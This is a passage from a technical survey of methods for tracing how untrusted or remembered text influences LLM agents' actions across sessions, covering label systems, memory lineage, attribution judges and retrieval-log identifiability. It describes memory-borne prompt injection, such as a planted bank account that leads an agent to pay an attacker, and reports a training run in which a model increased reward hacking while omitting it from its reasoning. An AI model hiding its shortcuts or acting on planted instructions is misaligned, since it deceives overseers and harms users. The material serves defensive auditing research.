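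To find out how the irrelevant text does harm, Kukreja and colleagues looked at the heads that attended to it while giving less support to the right answer. They split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text promoted related words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support mainly because the question contributed less. The irrelevant text therefore did harm by changing how the model used other text, so its influence is hard to find by looking for its content in the output.

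Blocking attention to the added context in about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the accuracy that four models had lost to distracting text on four harder tasks. This is evidence that attention to the text caused part of the loss. However, these tasks are a less clean test of whether the text reached the output. In one of them, an irrelevant sentence in a math problem cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, but some of the wrong answers may have used a number from that sentence, which would mean the sentence did reach the output.

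Reach is close to the right standard for a policy against copying untrusted text into an email. An auditor who wants to know why an agent made a mistake needs a broader standard, since the cause may be a long, irrelevant file that left no trace in the answer. Secrecy also needs a broader standard. A judge would decide that the secret PIN had not reached the lists of random numbers that revealed it, so Sightline could drop the PIN's label every time and none of those misses would count toward the 1%.

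## Following information through memory from one session to the next

The methods described so far can connect an action to an entry the model received. In an agent with a memory, that entry is often the agent's own summary of something it read days earlier. An auditor who traces a bad payment to the summary still has to find the summary's source, which the agent's software may not have recorded.

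### How an origin disappears

In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent reads a confidential forecast for a project called Atlas and saves a note about it in memory. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report. The agent retrieves the note and writes that Atlas should bring in $84.6 million this quarter. The log of the second session contains the note and the report but not the original document, and nothing marks the figure as confidential.

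The origin of stored information can get lost at several points. Summarising replaces the original wording, so a search for copied text may find nothing. Saving the summary creates a new entry with the agent as its author. If the agent later merges that entry with other notes, the result has several origins, and the software has to keep all of them. Retrieval then selects entries by meaning, regardless of where they came from.

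Digital signatures aren't enough to trace information between sessions, because a signature proves who wrote an entry but doesn't show what the writer had read. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reports a scripted test in which an agent summarised an outside company's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. The summary had a valid signature from the user's own account, so a defence that checked only signatures failed to block an email that the agent should not have sent.

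Stored text can do harm even if it contains no instructions. In an example from *SPA*, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account number that an attacker put there. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. The agent follows the user's instruction and sends the money to the attacker.

### Labels stored with files

FIDES labels whatever a tool writes, but Cai and colleagues point out that labels like these disappear at the end of a session unless something saves them. Four of the researchers behind FIDES have since helped to build a system that does. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a command shell for agents that keeps labels on files. When the agent runs a command, a monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. The command's label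 is

> label(command) = label(agent's context) ⊕ labels of opened files ⊕ labels of contacted servers

If the agent passes hidden variables to the command, Flowsh also joins their labels into the command's label. Every file the command creates gets the resulting label, and every file it changes gets the join of that label and the file's old label. Flowsh stores the labels in the files' extended attributes, which Linux provides for information about a file, so they survive the end of the session and a restart of the computer. A command that opens the file a week later, in a new conversation, picks up the label.

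A link in Flowsh records access. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, even if the command reads one line or nothing. Flowsh ignores the order of events within a command, so if a command writes one file and then opens a secret one, the first file gets the secret label too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a label can therefore include inputs that had no influence on the output. Flowsh gives its links no weights and has no threshold, so it never drops one for being weak. If the monitor fails to record an access, the command gets the most restrictive label.

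Because one label covers the whole file, keeping all of an agent's notes in one file could be a problem. Each new note adds its label to the file's, so every note ends up with the labels of everything the agent has ever noted. Separate files avoid this, as long as the agent doesn't open them all at once.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks with GPT-6.2 Sol, running each task three times. With nobody to approve exceptions, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. With an ideal approver, it completed 45 of the 51 runs and asked for approval about 1.2 times per completed task. An agent in a permissive sandbox, which had to ask about every call it couldn't guarantee was safe, asked 6.7 times per completed task. None of the attacks on Flowsh succeeded in either setting. But only one kind of task, planning a week's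 work, spanned two sessions, so these results are weak evidence about how well labels work on notes accumulated over months.

### Labels checked across queries

SPA, which has the agent write its whole plan before acting, stores each result as a value, its label, and a description of the value. When the user makes a new request, the planning model receives only the descriptions of earlier results, so text inside a stored value can't influence the new plan. If the plan needs a stored value, it includes a step that retrieves the value with its original label.

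SPA labels each step by the inputs it uses and the conditions it depends on:

> label(step) = label(control context) ⊕ label(input 1) ⊕ … ⊕ label(input n)

The control context combines the label of the user's request with the labels of any conditions or loops around the step. If a model summarises an untrusted email, the summary is untrusted as well.

These links are narrower than Flowsh's because they come from the inputs that the plan specifies for a step, not from every file that a command opened. They still record access rather than influence, because a summary gets the labels of every document that went into it, whether or not the model used that document. SPA has no weights or threshold either. If a label fails a check before a tool call, the program rejects the whole plan.

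To test the reuse of stored results, SPA's developers split the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depended on earlier results. The agent completed 62.5% of the tasks with the label checks off and 35.3% with them on. The checks stopped about 45% of the runs, mostly because a plan passed data from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted inputs. The stored values were hidden from the planning model, but when an earlier request had saved what a later one needed, the later plan still retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the checks and 89.9% with them.

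The attack results are less informative. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the checks and 0.2% with them. Even when the planning model could read the stored values, only 0.6% succeeded. The developers note that their attack is a weak test of instructions stored in memory that take effect on a later request, so the case for SPA against delayed attacks depends mainly on its design.

### Signed histories with weighted links

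Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage can drop a link because it seems weak, which Flowsh and SPA never do. Each entry in its memory is a signed record that contains the text, the writer, a trust level, and a list of parents with a weight for each. If an attacker edits a stored label, the signature no longer matches. MemLineage also adds each entry to an append-only log, so it deletes an entry by adding a marker and leaving the original in place.

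An entry p is a parent of entry c if p was in the model's context when the agent wrote c. The link itself therefore records access. The weight w(p, c), normally between 0 and 1, is meant to estimate how much p influenced c. Ouyang and Hou propose three ways to set it:

- **Uniform:** every parent gets a weight of 1.
- **Judge:** a second language model rates how much each parent influenced the new entry.
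- **Attention:** the program adds up the model's attention from the new entry to the parent.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside. A new entry gets the worst level among its parents with weights above a threshold τ:

> trust(c) = max of trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

A link at or below the threshold has no effect on the new entry's trust level. If none of the links exceeds the threshold, the program treats the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou first describe this default as conservative but later acknowledge that it is the most permissive default for the check on sensitive actions. They also prove that an entry can't count as trusted if a chain of links, all above the threshold, connects it to an untrusted entry.

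This guarantee depends on the weights. Ouyang and Hou simulate a judge that gives the first link in a chain a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before, so the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.5, the outside label reaches the second summary but not the third. With τ at 0.3, it reaches the fourth. A developer who raises the threshold to be stricter therefore weakens the protection.

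The falling weights came from a script, and the researchers didn't measure whether a real judge's scores would behave this way. Each score compares an entry with its immediate parents, so the scores need not fall along a chain. But a single low score can be enough to make the program lose track of where the information came from. If the program wrongly treats the third summary as trusted, the next entry inherits that mistake even if its link gets a perfect score.

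In the main tests, MemLineage blocked all three scripted attacks, but it used uniform weights and so relied on access alone, as Flowsh does. These results therefore don't test estimates of influence either. When the researchers repeated the two-session test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. They left tests of the attention weights to future work.

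Links can also be missing. Unless a developer lists an entry's parents, MemLineage takes them from the agent's most recent retrieval. If an agent searches twice and then writes a summary of everything it found, the summary could therefore lack a link to the results of the first search. The paper confirms that an entry with no recorded parents passes the check. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocks the agent from acting on a reminder that the user dictated directly, since that has no parents either.

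The threshold is less of a problem for an auditor than for an automatic check. The signed record keeps every parent and its weight, including the weak parents that the program ignored when it set the trust level, so an auditor investigating a payment can follow those links too.

### NeuroTaint's graph and text matching

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues built, first records an agent's run as a graph and assesses influence only at the end. Each node in the graph is a tool call, with its arguments, labels and session. Each edge has a label, the kind of evidence for the connection and a confidence score. When the agent saves an item to memory, NeuroTaint saves the item's labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the item, even days later.

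A restored label shows only that the agent had access to text with that origin. NeuroTaint doesn't report a flow until the agent calls a sink. It then compares the call's arguments with each source whose label reaches the call, in up to four stages:

1. **Marker.** While the agent is running, NeuroTaint adds a random code to the text that a source returns. If the code turns up in the sink's arguments, the match is certain.
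2. **Wording.** It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 is enough, which is three words of a 20-word message if the program counts words.
3. **Meaning.** It converts both texts to embeddings and measures their similarity. The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. **Fragments.** It splits the source into short groups of sentences and compares each one with the arguments. This can find a hidden instruction in a long web page whose other text has nothing to do with the call.

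The first stage requires control over what the source returns, so it can't mark a web page that the agent reads directly. The other three stages look for similarity, which can exist without influence.

### A question instead of a rerun

If no text matches, NeuroTaint uses a language model to compare the original history with a copy in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call and rates its confidence. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

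In this step, the program makes one call to a judge model on the auditor's side, using 457 tokens on average, and does not rerun the agent. The judge's answer is therefore a prediction of what a removal test would find. One example in the paper describes the step as querying the agent again, but the prompt and token figures don't support that description. The judge also assigns its own confidence score, which Cai and colleagues caution against treating as a calibrated probability.

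NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so even a perfect judge would miss the influence of duplicate entries, as happens when entries are removed one at a time. A yes-or-no answer also can't show that an entry made an action slightly more likely.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues created TaintBench, a benchmark that tests whether a program can find flows from sources to sinks. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, ran each scenario five times, and a scenario counted as flagged if a program raised an alarm in at least three runs.

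| | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of flows that the program found, and F1 is high only if both are. One of the largest differences between NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline was in flows that crossed from one session or agent to another. NeuroTaint found 28 of these 30 flows, and FIDES found 5.

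NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten, repeated rewording or a delay in memory left too little similarity for a match. In the other three, the source influenced which tool the agent called or how it called it, but left little trace in the arguments.

Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios in which the agent's output covered the same topic as the source without depending on it. The benchmark contains only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got all of them wrong. Another false alarm came from the six scenarios in which the model could have produced the text from its training, and the last came from the remaining 180 scenarios without a flow.

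Shared topics would be much more common in an agent's memory than in TaintBench, because retrieval selects entries that resemble the task. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow involved a shared topic, and NeuroTaint's error rate on each type of scenario stayed the same, it would raise about 101 false alarms instead of 16, and its precision would fall from 0.92 to about 0.65.

### Intended flows and actual flows

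With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall falls to 0.547. The drop may come from how TaintBench labels its scenarios rather than from worse auditing. A stronger model more often declines to follow a planted instruction, so the run can end before the agent calls the sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by the flow it was supposed to produce, so it counts a miss when NeuroTaint correctly finds no flow in such a run.

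Cai and colleagues acknowledge that recall here depends both on whether a flow happened and on whether NeuroTaint found it. They don't report how many flows happened, so the published figures can't separate the two. Current models are stronger than Opus 4.6 and may stop even more of the attacks. To measure recall on actual flows, someone would have to label whether the flow happened in each completed run, ideally after rerunning the agent without the source.

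Two of the researchers checked all 400 scenario designs and a sample of runs before comparing the programs. This guards against badly built scenarios, but the researchers still designed the benchmark around the same three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. Few independent tests are available for comparison. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain of evidence in an agent's run.

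NeuroTaint's ordinary semantic threshold is 0.60, but according to the paper, "Safe-control policies use a stricter semantic threshold of 0.95". If this refers to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint needed much stronger evidence to raise an alarm in the cases where an alarm would be wrong. An auditor with a real log wouldn't know which cases those were.

The FIDES baseline is also weak. A program that flagged every scenario would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. On four frameworks, the baseline raised no alarms in any of the 80 scenarios, which may mean it wasn't properly connected to those frameworks. Excluding these four would raise its F1 to only about 0.58.

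A deeper problem is that FIDES was built to block dangerous flows, not to attribute them, so false alarms about influence are part of its design. FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same on two older benchmarks that measure whether an agent did something unsafe, with both above 0.99 on InjecAgent and at 0.760 on the part of ToolEmu that the researchers used. TaintBench is good evidence that saving labels helps to find flows between sessions, but weaker evidence that NeuroTaint can tell which entries an agent used.

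### The refund rule on Monday and Thursday

Suppose that on Monday the agent reads the refund rule in a staff handbook, also reads a repair guide, and then saves a note: "Small refunds don't need a manager." On Thursday, a new session retrieves only this note, and the agent approves the $80 refund. An auditor wants to trace the approval back to the handbook and not to the repair guide, which didn't influence it.

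| Scheme | What a link records | Origins traced through the note | How the handbook can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowsh | Access | Handbook and repair guide | A program outside the shell changes the note's label |
| SPA | Access by a particular step | Handbook, if the summary step used nothing else | The shop gives the handbook the wrong label to begin with |
| MemLineage, uniform weights | Access | Handbook and repair guide | The note has no recorded parents |
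| MemLineage, judge | Estimated influence | Whichever parents score above the threshold | The judge scores the handbook too low |
| NeuroTaint | Access through memory, then estimated influence at the sink | Handbook, if the text matches or the judge finds that the note mattered | Another entry also permits the refund |

In Flowsh and SPA, labels can be sets of names, as in the earlier refund example. Flowsh adds both documents to the note's label because the agent had read both when it wrote the note. If the agent adds the note to a file that already holds a hundred others, the label on Thursday's approval includes the origins of every note in the file.

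The approval contains only an order number and an amount, but SPA can still connect it to the handbook. Its plan would retrieve the note, have a separate model work out whether $80 counts as a small refund, and call the refund tool only if it does. Because the call depends on that condition, it gets the handbook's label. If the shop had marked the handbook as untrusted and required trusted inputs for refunds, SPA would reject the plan before the agent paid anything.

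In MemLineage, suppose the judge gives the handbook 0.6 and the repair guide 0.1, with a threshold of 0.3. The note then correctly takes its trust level from the handbook alone. If the judge instead gives the handbook 0.25 because the note shares so few words with it, the program treats the note as trusted, even if the handbook came from an outsider. On Thursday, MemLineage checks memories that the call's arguments mention, so it might also miss a note that led the agent to make the call but isn't mentioned in the arguments.

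NeuroTaint would restore the handbook's label when the agent retrieved the note. Its text matching would probably find no match in an order number and an amount, so the outcome would depend on the judge. If the note was the only entry that permitted the refund, the judge should predict that the agent would not have approved the refund without it, and NeuroTaint would report the flow. If Thursday's session also retrieved a second copy of the rule, the judge should predict that the agent would have approved the refund either way. The handbook would then be in NeuroTaint's graph but not in its report.

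## What recorded runs and retrieval logs can show

An auditor can't always rerun an agent, because the company may have replaced the model, changed the data, or never saved the state that a rerun needs. The auditor usually still has a recording of each run, with the text the model received and the actions that followed. There may also be a log of which memories the program retrieved in thousands of runs and whether each run succeeded. Only the recording can connect a memory to a particular action. The log can relate memories to average success, but not when the program retrieves them in the most common way.

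### Following an entry through one run

MemUse, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Delivered, Not Used* in November 2026, works from the recording alone:

1. It finds the exact text of the entry that the model received.
2. It reconstructs everything else the model could see at that moment.
3. It sets a credit window, the steps whose actions the entry could explain. The window opens when the model receives the entry. It closes when a later copy takes over or the run ends.
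4. A judge model reads the recording and rates whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new to the agent, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that helped or did harm.
5. A program rejects the ratings if the judge has not read the required steps in full. To say that the agent acted on an entry, the judge must cite the step where it did. To say that an entry had no influence, it must read the whole credit window.

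An entry counts as acted on if an action uses a detail that only the entry supplied, if the agent credits the entry, or if the agent drops a recorded plan for the entry's plan right after receiving it. The judge's instructions illustrate this with an entry about a function called `fetch()`, which needs a delay between retries. The agent receives the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the entry. The verdict depends on what happened at step 4:

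| The agent at step 4 | Influence of the entry |
|---|---|
| Planned to add a delay | None, because the earlier plan explains the change |
| Asked whether the retries need a delay | Undetermined |
| Only printed the code, which has no delay | Acted on |

MemUse can therefore rule out that the agent already had the idea in writing, but not that the model would have thought of the delay anyway. Under the instructions, the entry gets credit in the last case even though a capable agent could have worked out the same fix from the code. The verdicts describe what happened in a run, and Xu and colleagues say they do not estimate what would have happened without the entry.

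The program's checks ensure the judge has read the evidence, but not that it has drawn the right conclusion. Because of these checks, the judge had to review 949 of 15,271 groups of deliveries again. In 809 of these, its first answer had been readable, and it changed a rating in only 17 of the 809. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often people would agree with the judge. They also gave the judge the correct solution to each task, which an auditor with a real log would rarely have.

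### Memory in 8,000 software tasks

Xu and colleagues tested MemUse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The agent used GPT-6 Luna with three memory systems. MemGovern offers a fixed library of lessons from past software fixes, Mem0 saves facts from the agent's conversations, and TencentDB Agent Memory writes general principles and reusable skills. Mem0 was tested in two configurations, making four in total, and the agent attempted every task four times with each, for 8,000 runs. The agent never used the feature that distinguished the two Mem0 configurations, so their results differ mainly by chance.

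| | MemGovern | Mem0, local | Mem0, local and global | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (73.0% without memory) | 73.4% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Added cost per task | 9% | 38% | 38% | 293% |
| Relevant share of an average delivery | 15.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 28.5% |
| Relevant entries left unused | 51% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| Entries acted on | 112 | 160 | 121 | 321 |
| Of these, helped / harmed | 84 / 10 | 108 / 2 | 86 / 2 | 143 / 2 |

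All four success rates were within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without memory, a smaller difference than the variation between runs without memory. The agent acted on 714 of about 172,000 judged entries. The judge rated 421 of these as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. About half of the 714 entries did not show up in the agent's actions until after the step in which it received them, so an auditor who checked only the agent's next move would miss them.

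"Unused" means only that the judge found no trace of use. The memory may still have influenced the agent. TencentDB inserted a block of general working principles into every model call. The judge rated the block relevant in all 1,996 runs that received it, but found that the agent acted on it in only nine. Coding agents already do what general advice recommends, such as running the tests, so no action can show that the advice came from memory. MemUse can't distinguish between the block having no effect and the block making careful work slightly more likely in every run.

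Of the 383 runs in which the agent used an entry helpfully, 23.2% still failed. In one, the agent used a MemGovern lesson to repair a faulty subset check but left a related error in place, although fixing it was part of the lesson. Conversely, 5 of 16 runs with harmful use succeeded. A TencentDB skill written for a different bug led one agent to the wrong part of the program, but the agent found its mistake and fixed the bug.

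The 23.2% failure rate is not far below the 27% of tasks that the agent failed without memory. Most of the 383 runs with good use were on easy tasks, including 260 on tasks that the agent had solved all four times without memory. If these runs had succeeded as often as memory runs generally did on equally difficult tasks, about 285 would have succeeded, compared with the 294 that did. Nine extra successes in 8,000 runs would barely change the overall success rate.

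Changes in outcome were also poor evidence of memory's influence. In 87 runs, the agent failed a task it had always solved without memory, but the judge found harmful use in only one. In 71 runs, the agent solved a task it had always failed without memory, and the judge found helpful use in six. Chance probably explains most of the other changes, although influence that left no trace could explain some.

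One MemGovern lesson misled the agent in all four runs on the same bug in the Django web framework. The lesson came from an abandoned fix that removed an optimization, whereas the accepted fix kept and corrected it. Four similar failures are unlikely to be a coincidence, which strengthens the case that the lesson caused them, but only runs without the lesson could show that the agent would otherwise have avoided the mistake. The example also reveals a flaw in the test, since some of MemGovern's lessons came from earlier attempts to fix the benchmark's own bugs.

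### How often agents ignore what they remember

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can't complete without memory. For example, a customer agrees to a partial refund in one session, the amount changes in a later one, and the agent has to pay the new amount in a third. A program checks that the correct amount appears nowhere in the final session outside the agent's memory. Agents without memory never completed such a task in the main pilot, so a correct amount in the refund call almost certainly came from memory. This method avoids the main weakness of MemUse, but it only works for facts that someone has planted.

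With retrieval by similarity, the latest value was in the agent's context in 55 of the final sessions, and the agent failed to act on it in 25 of those (45%). The true failure rate may be lower, because the program counted a value as used only if that exact value appeared in the tool call. A person checked 100 cases and agreed with the program on 93. In the other seven, the person saw a use that the program had missed. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model.

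A stored value can influence an agent even if the agent doesn't act on it. In the recorded runs, the agent often had the old and new amounts side by side, and it sometimes averaged them or asked the user. If it asked because the amounts differed, both had influenced its decision to ask.

Other measurements look very different. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, had a model answer 1,540 questions about long conversations, once with memory and once without. In 4% to 8% of the questions, the model had relevant memories and still answered wrongly. The rates differ partly because the studies count different things:

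| Study | Task | What counts as unused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fixing bugs | A relevant entry with no sign of use | 51–80% of relevant entries |
| Mishra and Mishra | Using tools with a revised fact | The latest value is missing from the tool call | 45% of 55 sessions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Answering questions | The answer is the same without memory | 7–29% of questions |

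Tasks also differ in how much they need memory. Answering a question about a private conversation requires knowing what the people said, but the agent in the MemUse tests solved 328 of the 500 bugs on every attempt without memory, so an entry can be relevant to a bug and still add nothing the agent needs.

Yuan and colleagues' comparison is a removal test on the whole memory, so it requires generating a second answer. A company that already has recordings of runs without memory can use them to make a similar comparison. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A judge model compared each failure with a successful run and located the first point where the two diverged. It attributed 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed and found no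 link to memory in the rest.

The 52% could be too high, because two runs of the same agent often diverge by chance, and a judge looking for a cause may find a plausible one in the memory. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without any memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs.

### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a recording includes this reasoning, it can show influence that isn't visible in the action. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 a full transcript of the earlier sessions. In some runs, the model quoted the agreed refund amount but declined to pay it because the only evidence of approval was its own earlier messages, and asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead. A program that looked for the amount in a refund call would count the memory as unused, although the memory apparently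 led to the refusal.

That explanation is plausible, but it is the model's own account. An auditor could test it by adding a supervisor's approval to the transcript and checking whether the agent then pays. Without such a test, the auditor doesn't know whether the missing approval caused the refusal.

What models leave out of their written reasoning is harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training had penalized the model for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly), and the penalty had accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share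 of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept writing about hacks at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the example to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

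The experiment was about shortcuts, so its percentages don't transfer to memories. But it does show that when a model's text doesn't mention a reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason played no part. Even at the start of the run, the model left about one hack in nine out of its reasoning. An auditor also needs to know how the developer trained the model, because an omission is weaker evidence if training discouraged the model from mentioning the reason.

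Some models can also change their reasoning on purpose. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with a high score can manipulate that text more easily, though the score doesn't show that it hides its reasons. If the refund agent writes that it relied on the rule, the auditor should test the rule first. The auditor learns very little about the refund log if the agent doesn't mention it.

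### Why a top-k log can't determine a memory's value

A retrieval log contains much less than a recording. For each run, or episode, it shows which memories the program retrieved and whether the agent succeeded. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, also from November 2026, examines whether such a log is enough to determine how much each memory contributes to success.

In the simplest model, each memory adds a fixed amount to the chance of success:

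> chance of success = b + sum of θᵢ over the retrieved memories

Here b is the baseline, the chance of success with nothing retrieved, and θᵢ is the value of memory i. Suppose every episode retrieves exactly k memories. Now raise every memory's value by some amount s and lower the baseline by ks. The predicted chance of success becomes

> (b − ks) + sum of (θᵢ + s) = b − ks + sum of θᵢ + ks = b + sum of θᵢ

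Suppose a model predicts each episode's outcome by adding the values of the retrieved memories to a baseline. In a top-k log, every episode retrieves k memories, so raising every memory's value by the same amount and lowering the baseline by k times that amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Both sets of values fit the log equally well, so no memory's value is identifiable, meaning that the data can't determine it. More episodes don't help, because each new one also retrieves k memories.

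The full theorem also covers memories that interact, as the two copies of the refund rule do. It measures each memory's value by its Shapley value, which divides joint effects among the memories involved. Interactions add unknowns to the model, but if they are held fixed, the same adjustment is still possible: every Shapley value can rise by s while the baseline falls to compensate.

### Four memories retrieved in pairs

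Suppose a store holds four memories, A to D, and the agent retrieves each of the six possible pairs many times. That gives six success rates and only five unknowns, the baseline and four values, so the log seems to contain more than enough information. The six rates are:

| Pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

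All three of these explanations predict exactly those rates:

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| s = −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Memory D is useless in the first explanation, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. Someone deciding whether to delete it can't learn from the log which explanation is true. Standard statistical software would still return an answer. If it used the solution with the smallest sum of squares, a common default, it would give D a value of 0.05 whichever explanation was true, and the output wouldn't show that it had chosen among several solutions.

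The differences between memories are the same in every row. For example, A is worth 0.2 more than D in all three. A developer who will always retrieve two memories can therefore use this log to choose the two that work best together, but the log can't show whether a memory is worth having at all.

Retrieving a different number of memories in some episodes distinguishes the explanations. If the agent sometimes retrieved only A, the explanations would predict success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 for those episodes, and enough episodes would show which was right. Episodes with no retrieved memories would also help, because they measure the baseline directly. If pairs of memories can interact, the log must include at least three different retrieval sizes to determine the baseline, each memory's effect and the interactions.

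### Fourteen benchmarks and none of their values

The paper checked 14 memory benchmarks at every retrieval size each one uses, and none of the 55 resulting configurations determined the value of a single memory. This follows from the theorem, because each configuration retrieved the same number of memories for every question with access to the same ones. The check also shows that this practice is almost universal. The benchmarks may still be good at measuring whether agents answer correctly, which is what they were designed to do.

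Varying the retrieval size would not be enough for most of the benchmarks, because 12 of the 14 give each question, document or conversation its own memories. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, each question has about ten memories and the agent answers it once, so the outcome can determine the value of at most one of them.

A retrieval log also cannot separate the effects of two memories if the program retrieves them in exactly the same episodes. Raising the value of one and lowering the other's by the same amount changes no prediction, so the log can determine at most their total value. This problem will often affect near-identical entries, such as the two copies of the refund rule, because they tend to rank together for every query.

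### Changing retrieval to learn more

LEDGER, the paper's proposed method, first tests which values the log determines. It estimates those values, reports the others as undetermined, and merges memories that always appear together. It also changes future retrieval by varying the number of memories retrieved for each query. It fills about 40% of the places with the least-retrieved of the 20 most relevant memories, and the rest with the closest matches.

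To test this, the paper pooled the memories of 300 HotpotQA questions into one store of 2,971 and asked each question 24 times. Ordinary top-k retrieval determined 0.1% of the memories' values, even though the number retrieved varied among three, five and eight, because it always takes the top of the same ranking. A question's best match is in every retrieved set, so its value is hard to separate from the baseline, and the fourth and fifth matches are always retrieved together. LEDGER mixed in different memories on each pass and determined 79.7% of the values.

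On 1,600 other HotpotQA questions, LEDGER's retrieval lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.2). The loss came from questions for which top-k had already found all the evidence. On those questions, the rarely used memories sometimes displaced something the agent needed. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, top-k found only about a quarter of the evidence, and LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither figure includes the accuracy lost by pooling separate stores, which was 15.7 points on another benchmark, LongMemEval.

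Even when a memory's value is determined, meaning that enough data would eventually reveal it, the estimate can be very uncertain. In the HotpotQA test, each memory appeared in about 13 episodes on average. If the agent answers roughly 70% of questions correctly, the paper's formula implies a 95% interval of at least ±0.25 for a typical memory, and more than ±0.5 if the intervals have to hold for all the memories at once. Most memories probably change the chance of success by much less than that, so a company would need many more episodes to say which ones help.

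The estimates can also mislead because retrieval depends on the query, and some queries are harder than others. A note about disputed refunds is retrieved mostly in difficult cases, so the agent may fail more often when it has the note, even if the note helps. More data won't fix this problem. The paper acknowledges that on real logs its values describe an association between retrieval and success, which may not be the effect of the memory.

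### Average value and a single decision

Suppose a shop stores a note that its refund agent should refuse any request without a receipt. Over a year, the note turns ten wrong approvals into correct refusals and ten correct approvals into wrong refusals. Its average effect on accuracy is zero, but it changed 20 decisions. A developer might reasonably delete the note as useless, while an auditor investigating one of the wrong refusals would need to identify it as the cause.

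A memory that is valuable on average may have had no influence on a particular decision. The customer's shipping address is essential when the agent sends a parcel, so it could have a high average value, but it played no part in the $80 refund. A retrieval log also records whether the agent succeeded rather than what it chose. If the refund log makes the agent more likely to approve every request, it helps with valid requests and does harm with invalid ones, and the two effects can cancel out in its average value.

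The shop could not even get an average for some entries. The address and the fraud note belong to one customer, and if that customer has made only one request, both appear in only one logged episode. A recording of that episode would be more useful than the log. If the instructions did not already state the $100 limit, MemUse might attribute the approval to the rule, or to both copies of it. It would probably find no use of the address or the refund log. It would be more likely to identify the fraud note as evidence if the agent had written that the account was clean, but the recording still wouldn't show what the agent would have done with a flagged account.
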